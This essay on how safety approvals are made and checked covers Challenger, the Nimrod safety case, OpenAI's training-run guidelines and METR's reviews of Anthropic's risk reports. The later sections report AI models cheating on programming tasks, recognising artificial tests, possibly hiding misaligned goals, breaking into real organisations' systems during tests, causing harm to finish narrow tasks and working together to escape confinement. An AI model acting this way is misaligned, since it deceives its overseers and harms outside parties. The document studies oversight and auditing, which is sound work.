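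The usual justification is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let *p* be the probability that the system is unsafe, *L* the loss from approving an unsafe system and *D* the loss from refusing a safe one. On average, approval is the better choice only if

*pL* < (1 − *p*)*D*, which means *p* < *D* / (*D* + *L*)

If a wrong approval would be 1,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the approver should refuse unless *p*, the probability that the system is unsafe, is below 1 in 1,001. An objector who shows a 1 per cent chance that the system is unsafe has therefore justified refusal, even though the system is probably safe.

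*D* can be large. Refusing a better collision-warning system leaves pilots with the old one, so the approver has to compare a new system with what people will use otherwise. But *D* also tends to get more attention than it deserves, because the duty-holder can say exactly what a month's delay will cost, while the people who would be hurt in an accident are seldom at the meeting.

### Votes, vetoes and dissent

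Organisations often give the decision to several people, and the voting rule then matters as much as who they are. Suppose three reviewers each object to 60 per cent of unsafe systems and mistakenly object to 10 per cent of safe ones. If they judge independently, the results are as follows.

| Rule | Unsafe systems stopped | Safe systems stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer can refuse | 94% | 27% |
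| A majority can refuse | 65% | 3% |
| All three must agree to refuse | 22% | 0.1% |

Giving each reviewer a veto makes sense when a wrong approval is much worse than a wrong refusal. But it also stops more than a quarter of safe systems, so reviewers will come under pressure not to use their vetoes. It helps if a refused duty-holder can fix the problem and resubmit quickly.

These figures are too optimistic if the reviewers share a source of information. If all three rely on one summary, and that summary omits the flaw for 30 per cent of unsafe systems, the veto rule stops only about 66 per cent of all unsafe systems. Adding a fourth reader of the same summary raises this to 68 per cent. Having one of the three read the underlying evidence would probably raise it more.

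A dissent is a formal objection that does not stop the decision, so an organisation can allow far more people to dissent than it could trust with a veto, including junior engineers who know one component well. But a dissent is useful only if it reaches the approver in the dissenter's own words and somebody has to answer it.

### The Challenger teleconference

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, held a teleconference with NASA managers about the next morning's launch. The forecast was unusually cold, and the engineers feared that the rubber O-rings in the booster joints would be too stiff to seal in hot gas. Thiokol at first advised in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged this advice, and Thiokol's managers asked for time to confer. Four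 of them then voted to recommend launching, while the engineers had no vote. The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, described the call in an account published by the Online Ethics Center. NASA asked him several times to quantify his concerns. His general manager gave him a scolding look when he answered that he could not because he had already presented all his data and had been trying to get more since October.

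NASA's demand for numbers only partly explains the seven deaths. Boisjoly's judgement was sound, and he could explain it well. He had a physical mechanism, measurements of how the rubber sprang back at different temperatures, and a proposed limit of 53°F, but he had no probability of failure. The managers who wanted to launch had no figure for the probability that the joint would seal in such cold either, but nobody required one for the launch to go ahead. The burden of proof had moved from the people who wanted to launch to the people who objected. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that his side had ended up trying to prove that the motor would not work.

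Thiokol's managers were also less demanding about evidence that the joint was safe. They argued that it would seal at 30°F (−1°C) because small-scale tests at that temperature had shown no leaks. Boisjoly objected that the test ring was a solid block of metal, which did not flex as the real joint did. The test would therefore have shown no leak whether or not the real joint was safe.

A better explicit analysis would have helped the engineers. That evening the discussion of past flights concentrated on those with damaged O-rings, and one of them had taken place at 75°F (24°C), which made temperature look unimportant. The Presidential Commission later included the undamaged flights as well. All four flights at 63°F or below had heat damage to the O-rings, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the probability that the four coldest flights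 would all be among the seven damaged ones is

(7/24) × (6/23) × (5/22) × (4/21) ≈ 0.003

or about 1 in 300. This somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because analysts chose the comparison after the accident. It also isn't the probability of a disaster at 30°F, which nobody could have estimated reliably from flights at 53°F and above. But it would have been a good answer to anyone who cited the warm flight.

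The case therefore shows the danger of asking only the objectors for explicit evidence, not that approvers should stop asking for it. One disaster also can't show how often unquantified worries turn out to be right, because nobody writes case studies of launches that went well despite an engineer's fears. An approval process that let any such worry cancel a launch for good might never approve one, but the engineers in this case only wanted to wait for warmer weather.

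The objection also failed to reach the people who made the final decision. According to the Presidential Commission, they did not know about the recent O-ring problems, Thiokol's original written advice or the engineers' continuing opposition after their managers changed sides. Nor did they clearly understand a warning from another contractor, Rockwell, about ice on the launch pad. The Online Ethics Center adds that a NASA manager on the call had not passed the engineers' concerns on to other NASA officials. The Commission thought a launch would have been highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all this. It was judging in hindsight, but the final approver should still receive the original objection along with the recommendation that overruled it, since sending both takes little effort.

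### The Nimrod safety case

At Thiokol, some people objected but lost the argument. Hardly anybody examined the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, closely enough to object.

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no fire suppression system. The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the aircraft. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, it was prepared between 2001 and 2005 and cost £400,000.

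*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of an independent inquiry, found fault with all three organisations involved. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the analysis. It left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and some were both, according to a summary of the findings in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. One of these was Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire around the hot pipe. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the customer and the independent adviser the misleading impression that it had finished the job properly.

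QinetiQ, the independent adviser, should have caught this. Haddon-Cave found that it did not read BAE's reports, sent an inadequately briefed representative to the acceptance meeting and still signed off the work. The customer, a Ministry of Defence project team, also accepted the work. The team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and wrongly rated H73 as tolerable. The manufacturer could cite the adviser's approval, the adviser could cite the manufacturer's expertise, and the customer could cite both.

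Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing the case, and very few knew it existed. He thought military safety cases in general had come to produce "paper safety", because consultants wrote enormous documents, partly to justify their invoices, and began by assuming that the aircraft was safe.

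Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, writing them in-house and giving front-line crews and maintainers a major role. The new name alone would change little. In-house writers know the aircraft better, but they work for the service that wants to fly it, so outsiders need to challenge their work as much as a contractor's. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose concerns Haddon-Cave shared, made a more useful proposal. They wanted a case to argue that "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe, and to indicate where someone still has to act.

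The sign-off in 2004 would not have happened under a simple written criterion that forbade approval while any hazard that could destroy the aircraft was open or unclassified. An administrator with the hazard list could have applied it without knowing anything about fuel pipes. But the project team could have satisfied the criterion by classifying H73 as tolerable, as it later did. Someone who understood the aircraft also had to ask why fuel would not reach a pipe at 400 degrees.

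### Conditions and expiry

Approval with conditions is appropriate when a system's remaining dangers can be confined to certain uses. A condition can limit where the system operates, require work before operation begins, or require monitoring afterwards. Thiokol's 53°F limit would have been a good condition because anyone could have checked it with a thermometer.

"The operator will keep the fire risk under review" is a bad condition because it leaves out who must do what, by when, and what happens if they don't. Conditions can also be misused to approve an unfinished case. If the approver would refuse the system today without a certain repair, the operator has to complete that repair before starting operation, even if it promises to do so later.

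AI developers already impose conditions of this kind on themselves. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that staff were using for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's tests had not detected, so OpenAI paused access. The company built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control. It then restored limited access. OpenAI learned from watching the model in use that its original tests had been insufficient to support the first approval.

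An approval should also expire, so that the duty-holder has to make its case again. Otherwise, anyone who wants to withdraw the approval has to prove that the system has become dangerous, which reverses the burden of proof. A fixed expiry date is easy to enforce but doesn't account for what happens before then, so the approver should also specify events that end the approval early, such as a change to the design, use outside the approved limits or evidence against an important claim.

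The Nimrod fire shows why an approval should name the events that would reopen the safety case. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Aerossurance quotes the Review's view that this should have been a "wake up call". If the approval had named duct failure as one of those events, someone would have had to re-examine H73 almost two years before the fire.

For software that changes every few weeks, a yearly review is too slow. An approver could set a date a few months away, as DeepMind informally did for its scheming case, and a capability score. The approval would lapse on that date or when the software reached that score, whichever came first.

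### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines that apply many of these ideas to the training of its most advanced models. They cover reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. A model can do harm during this training, before its release, if it escapes the computing environment meant to contain it.

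The most detailed summary is by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on a Chinese financial news site. The decision would run as follows:

1. The training team writes a safety case covering the model's alignment training, its containment and the monitoring of its behaviour.
2. Someone else writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
3. The training team has to respond.
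4. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of the research department or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run.
5. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
6. If a new problem could invalidate the case, such as a newly discovered security hole, the company immediately starts a plan to pause every affected run.

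A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert within a set time. This rule is well designed because training stops by default when people fail to respond.

The dissent report addresses one of the failures at Thiokol, because its author can get an answer without winning an argument in a meeting. The vetoes are less independent than they look. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), another Chinese report, senior research leaders answer for the run's safety case, and this should count in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to take safety seriously, but they are also responsible for getting the model trained. If the research leader with a veto is also in charge of the run, the independent protection comes from the other two vetoes.

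The guidelines were not fully in force when OpenAI published them. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a run continues, calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says OpenAI is still working on a framework to codify the practices. According to both Chinese reports, OpenAI was already putting the recommendations into effect internally and expected to revise them, but neither report specifies which ones had taken effect. The dissent report, the vetoes and the pause plan are therefore best described as voluntary commitments that OpenAI was introducing and could change.

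OpenAI has shown that it will stop work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards. In September it dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). These decisions required the company to give something up, which makes them better evidence than a policy document. But the pause came before the guidelines, and dropping the release was not a decision about training. Neither shows whether one leader could stop a run that the others wanted to continue.

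Some legal duties apply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses risks from models covered by California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, for the risk that a model evades oversight, to some that it uses only internally. The September guidelines extend to training. According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California was still deciding how to implement its law more than a year after passing it.

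### Internal vetoes and outside regulators

OpenAI's rivals also approve their own systems. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) found that Anthropic's plan sent high-risk cases to its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, while Google DeepMind's had internal councils review and approve response plans.

An internal veto has advantages over a regulator's. The head of safety can see unreleased results, question the engineers the same day and stop a run before a regulator would have begun its review. A regulator depends on the company to tell it what matters, and the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX shows that this dependence can have disastrous results.

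An internal veto works only if someone who holds it wants to refuse approval. If the company's leaders all want to proceed, a regulator with the power to refuse can still do so. The chief executive or the board can also replace the people with vetoes or change their jobs. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding it, and TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes the company's statement that the research leaders in these areas all report to the head of safety. On either account, management decided how to organise the work.

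Dissent also depends on job security. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its safety case programme. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny acting outside the company's norms and warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They give only their side, and do not allege that they were dismissed for opposing a safety case. Still, anyone asked to write a dissent report soon afterwards would have had reason to wonder how frank to be. Guaranteeing protection for people who write these reports would help more than adding further statements in favour of openness.

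A company's veto cannot bind its competitors either. In September 2026, OpenAI called for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

Some arrangements fall between an internal veto and a state licence. State attorneys general secured commitments on safety decisions from OpenAI when it restructured. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the company, argues that safety decisions are the narrow area where the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI kept full control, and that the nonprofit must answer for how the company handled models that worked together to escape confinement. Governments could also require safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments consider using them to assess compliance with future regulation. A regulator would then need written criteria and people able to judge the arguments,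 or it would be signing off documents much as the Nimrod project team did. Outside auditors can supply some of that expertise, but their role is only advisory unless they can stop a run.

### A model decision record

A later reader should be able to work out what the approver knew, which doubts were open and why the approver accepted them, whoever makes the decision. Meeting minutes are rarely enough, because they tend to record only the outcome and who attended. In the hypothetical example below, an airport approves the driverless shuttle from the earlier discussion of review plans.

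| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approved with conditions on 4 May, before passenger service began |
| Scope | Six shuttles with software version 4.2, on the fixed route between terminals, at up to 30 km/h |
| Documents | Safety case, issue 7; acceptance criteria, issue 3, unchanged since the review started; assessors' full report |
| Main reasons | The assessors traced all 40 braking hazards to the original test records and repeated the calculations. The heater's battery now has its own fire barrier, which passed its test. |
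| Open hazards | None that could kill. Two minor ones, each with an owner and a date. |
| Accepted doubt | Nobody has tested the brakes on ice. The airport accepts this because the shuttles will not run in freezing weather. |
| Dissent | From the brake specialist: "The wet-weather tests used new pads. I can't put a number on it, but I don't trust worn ones." |
| Response | The specialist may be right. The operator will replace pads at half the normal wear until it has tested worn ones. The specialist accepts this as a temporary measure. |
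| Votes | Safety director, chief engineer and operations director approve. Each held a veto. |
| Conditions | No service below 3°C, enforced by an automatic lockout that the duty manager tests weekly. Early pad replacement, checked monthly by the maintenance manager. If either check fails, service stops. |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or at once if anyone changes the brakes, battery or software, or if a shuttle overruns a stop by more than a metre |
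| Power to suspend | Any controller can stop all six shuttles. Restarting them after a safety stop needs a new decision. |

The approver should sign the record before the system starts operating and never edit it afterwards, so that an investigator can distinguish the reasons that led to the decision from those people thought of after an accident. If someone discovers a mistake, they can add a dated correction.

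The entries for dissent and response need the most care. If a secretary shortens the specialist's objection to "concerns raised about brake pads; resolved", the record omits the fact that the tests used new pads, which an engineer investigating an overrun would need to know. Before signing, the approver can give the record to a colleague who took no part in the decision and ask what new fact would reverse it. If the colleague can't tell, the record does not yet contain the reasons for the decision.

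## Checking an approval that has been given

An approval records what the approver believed on the day of signing. The approver may have missed something, and the system or its surroundings may change later. Later checks range from an afternoon spent reading the paperwork to a complete new review, and different checks find different kinds of mistake.

### What each check can find

In an audit of the record, the auditor compares the documents with the procedure. They can find out whether the acceptance criteria changed during the review, whether every open hazard had an owner, and whether the summary matches the data behind it. This needs little specialist knowledge. An audit of the Nimrod's hazard list, for example, could quickly have exposed the unfinished work. But the auditor takes the technical content as given, so they will miss a mistake that everyone documented properly.

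A second full review can catch that mistake because a new team reads the argument and evidence for itself, ideally before learning what the first team decided. It takes far more work, as the months spent on DeepMind's scheming case showed. If both teams tend to miss the same problems, their agreement adds little assurance.

Independent testers can instead repeat only the tests on which the conclusion depends. Suppose a developer reports that a safeguard never failed, when it really fails once in 100 attempts. Testers who make 300 attempts have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the safeguard fails once in 10,000 attempts, their chance is only 3 per cent. Repeating tests therefore catches gross errors and false reports, but is a weak check on claims about rare failures. It also cannot show that a test measured the wrong thing. Testers need a different test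 of the same claim to find that out. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, lists both confirming a developer's results and adding independence of method as purposes of outside assessment.

Incident monitoring compares the case's assumptions with what happens in use. For each important assumption, someone has to decide what observation would show it to be false, and then look for it. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, which roughly 50,000 people used. Comparing the number of conversations held with the number screened each week would have exposed the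 gap within days. This monitoring can't test an assumption that nobody wrote down.

A change to the system should also reopen the safety case. Reviewers then look for every claim that depended on the old version. When Boeing extended MCAS, for instance, each argument that relied on the old limits needed another review. Noticing that a change matters is hard, so the duty-holder should record which claims depend on which components before anyone modifies them.

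### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most detailed public series of such checks in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Between October 2025 and October 2026 it reviewed four arguments by Anthropic that its models posed little risk of catastrophe. Anthropic was already using the models, so METR was checking decisions the company had made. METR gave separate verdicts on whether a claim was true and whether Anthropic's reasoning supported it.

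| Review | Claim | Access | Verdict on the conclusion | Verdict on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers, one staff interview | Agreed | Mostly adequate, with three significant issues |
| March 2026 | Catastrophic risk from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed, helped by weeks of use without a major incident | Several supporting claims weak |
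| May 2026 | Risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Survey questions, some monitoring results, internal review, material from March | Agreed, relying on outside evidence | Inadequate to establish the conclusion |
| October 2026 | Risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings was low in July | Internal version of the report only | Best guess was to agree, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited | Far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment |

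The first argument appeared in Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. An outsider reviewing it had to rely on many facts that only Anthropic knew. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR wrote out its assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. It also asked for Anthropic's staff to be allowed to see the answers. METR then interviewed an employee who had not seen the answers, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It had wanted to interview more people but managed only one before publishing.

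Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning during training. Such pressure matters because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to leave out its real motives, and Anthropic's case relied partly on reading that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones.

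In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* expressed more doubt about the argument. It marked as "Uncertain" Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR expected the model to recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial, and it knew of misbehaviour that the tests had not caught. On one set of long programming tasks, METR found the model cheating in more than 10 per cent of runs. METR still agreed with the overall conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

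A few weeks without incident are weak evidence by themselves. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who starts with no view and sees four weeks without incident should give another 48 such weeks a probability of 4/52, or about 8 per cent. Heavy use makes each week stronger evidence than this calculation implies. But some of the dangers under review, such as a model planting weaknesses in code for a later model to exploit, might cause no visible incident for months.

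The absence of known incidents also depends on how hard people have looked. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed in August, while assembling material to share with METR, that the search had missed some relevant transcripts. These contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026. It happened before METR began its March review, but Anthropic had not yet found it. The test lacked the usual cyber safeguards, so METR's remark about public use was still accurate. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

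METR recommended in March that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10 per cent of use to nearly all of it. A perfect monitor that covers a random tenth of sessions has a 10 per cent chance of catching a single bad act and a 65 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten. This coverage may be enough to detect repeated bad acts, but not a rare act of sabotage.

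The May verdict criticised the reasoning more harshly than any before it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's survey of 16 staff on whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic had reported that none of them thought so, but three had at first answered that it was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic questioned these five again, and four changed their answers. The fifth never answered directly, but METR found that Anthropic had counted this as a "no". An auditor with the raw answers could have found that mistake without knowing anything about AI.

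A deeper fault of the survey was that its lowest option, "Unlikely", covered every probability below 50 per cent, so even 16 unanimous answers would have been compatible with a 40 per cent chance. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1 per cent. It also objected that AI could dangerously speed up research without replacing researchers, for example by running all the experiments while people still chose the direction. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests, and because after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field.

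Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based the fourth review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on Anthropic's internal report, and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still too limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the first two reviews, by contrast, METR had thought the redactions to Anthropic's reports were reasonable.

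METR agreed with the conclusions four times in a year, but its grounds for agreeing changed a great deal, which the verdicts alone do not show. Limited capability is the least durable of these grounds, because Anthropic is working to make its models more capable. The models, the subjects and METR's access all differed between reviews, so the series does not prove that Anthropic's arguments got worse. But a certifier would have had to treat the reviews differently. If the duty-holder bears the burden of proof, a case that fails to establish its conclusion should go back for more work, even if the conclusion is probably true. METR could publish its opinion but could not send a case back.

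### Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low"

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the incidents partly on poor operational security and partly on the models themselves, which had engaged in motivated reasoning and been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

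These were specific, documented events, but they did not determine the new rating. Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Somebody had to judge how much to infer from a break-in during a misconfigured test about the chance of a catastrophe in ordinary use. The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims, and most of them need a similar judgement. They include the claims that severe, hidden misalignment across all contexts is "very unlikely" and that the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent such misalignment from causing a catastrophe. Percentages would be easier to compare than these phrases, but experts would still have to supply them.

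Anthropic moved the rating in the cautious direction, which counts in its favour, but an outsider still can't tell what would move it to the next level. The company could have written down a rule in advance that any confirmed break-in by a model would raise the rating one step until an independent reviewer agreed to lower it. That rule might raise the rating unnecessarily after a minor incident, but it would stop the company from deciding what an incident means after learning how inconvenient it is.

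In the August report, Anthropic also had to judge whether AI was speeding up its own research. Its updated threshold for this referred to a doubling of the pace of progress compared with before AI helped. The change fits METR's objection in May about acceleration without full automation, though METR may not have caused it. Anthropic concluded that it had not reached the threshold, but said it was "less confident" in that assessment.

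METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on the private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Five days later Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The pace of research has no agreed unit, so a doubling is hard to measure. METR reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to read it.

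### The rules on auditing

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release such a model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

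California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but the Act does not require an independent audit to find out whether it has. An earlier version of the bill would have made audits compulsory from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing it. A company may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from what it publishes. To help later investigators, it has to describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

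The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, involves auditors. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

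The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. In the meantime, an auditor can check whether a company keeps its own promises, but has no common criterion for judging whether those promises are good enough. Hiring auditors first gives them time to learn how a company works, and people who have seen the real controls may help write better standards. The risk is that the standards will only describe what the companies already do.

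### Objections to outside reviews

Critics doubt that an outside reviewer can see enough or act on what it finds. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those people.

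Anthropic has since answered the complaint about access, at least partly. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), describes the arrangement the company announced on 15 October. Six METR staff have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, as well as company hardware and a workspace. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Assessors who work inside a company hear doubts that nobody writes down, which is how Downer says FAA officials learn whom to trust. But such assessors also become colleagues of the people they assess. The METR staff still depend on Anthropic's willingness to renew their access, so this part of Gyges's objection stands.

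More access has also brought more redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a serious reason, because publishing methods for faster AI research could itself increase risk. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and list important evidence it could not discuss, but readers have to trust METR's reading of that evidence.

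Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one. She also thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, so outsiders would do more good by producing new evidence than by auditing those claims. An audit can still establish whether a company ran the monitoring it described, but not whether that monitoring is enough. When published evidence is redacted, one compromise would be to let a second body, such as a government institute, read the full evidence and publish only whether it agrees with the first evaluator.

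Until the October arrangement, Anthropic could do more than redact METR's reviews. It had a general right to veto publication of the March, May and October 2026 reviews, which it did not use. A veto can distort the public record even if every published review is honest, because readers never see the ones a company suppresses. Anthropic let METR say publicly that the March and May reviews were under way, so people would have noticed if either had not been published. Allowing such an announcement puts almost no burden on a company and should be a minimum condition wherever a veto exists.

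Paying evaluators and selecting them raise separate problems. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, which developers publish about their models. Developers carried out 68 per cent of these evaluations themselves, and some of the outside evaluators received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. A developer can still influence an evaluator it does not pay. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off the final text.

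A defender can reply that clients pay assessors in many industries, and that somebody has to. The greater danger is that a company can choose a lenient assessor and drop a strict one. The White House accord allows this, because the companies hire the assessors. A regulator could collect the fees and assign the assessors, or require a company to explain publicly why it had replaced one. Either would be harder in AI than in engineering for now, because few organisations have the skill to assess AI systems.

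Outside reviews also arrive late. METR spent about ten weeks on the first review and three on the second. When it sent Anthropic its review of the February 2026 report at the end of April, the company already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, that the review did not cover. The October review came 14 weeks after the date Anthropic's assessment applied to. Staff with standing access should be able to start sooner. Slow reviews can't replace a check before release, but they are still useful for whatever carries over from one model to the next, such as the quality of a survey or the reach of a monitoring system.

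### Whether companies act on the findings

A check that finds a problem improves safety only if somebody fixes it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the broadest attempt to find out how often problems get fixed. Stephen Casper and colleagues collected 449 reports on advanced models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 findings and, using the developers' own safety frameworks as the standard, classified 211 as evidence of a credible safety hazard in an identifiable company's models.

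Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86 per cent), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a definite measure, such as a new safeguard, a change to the model or a restriction on access, that the company explicitly linked to the finding. The researchers found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 hazards, but binding action in only one case.

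The figure does not mean that companies ignored 86 per cent of the warnings. A company may fix a weakness quietly because announcing it would help attackers, or because it had already found the problem itself. The researchers also had to judge which responses were proportionate, and others might judge them differently. METR's reviews show that companies respond in ways this count would miss. For example, after Anthropic revised its report on Opus 4.6, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its March review. But Anthropic was changing a document, which is much easier than changing a model or its safeguards.

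If a company fixes a problem without announcing it, outsiders cannot tell that it was fixed. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and verifying the fixes. A regulator could start by requiring companies to answer every significant finding in writing within a fixed time. If publishing the answer would help an attacker, the company could send it to the evaluator in confidence. The evaluator could then repeat the original test and publish only whether the problem was gone.

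## Testing whether assessors and safety cases are reliable

An agency can check whether a single approval was sound, but to trust its method, it also needs to know whether another competent panel would have reached the same verdict and whether the process makes systems safer. Researchers have some evidence on how much assessors agree, but very little on whether the process makes systems safer.

### What disagreement reveals

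Suppose two assessors answer the same yes-or-no questions, each of which has a right answer. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so their average accuracy on those questions is one half. Where they agree, they may both be right or both be wrong. If they agree on a fraction *A* of the questions, their average accuracy must lie between

(1 − *A*) / 2 and (1 + *A*) / 2

Somebody is wrong whenever assessors disagree, so assessors who agree 60 per cent of the time are right at most 80 per cent of the time on average. High agreement does not prove accuracy, because assessors who agree 95 per cent of the time could be right about almost everything or wrong about almost everything. Competent people are seldom wrong that often, though they may have learned the same mistakes from the same textbooks.

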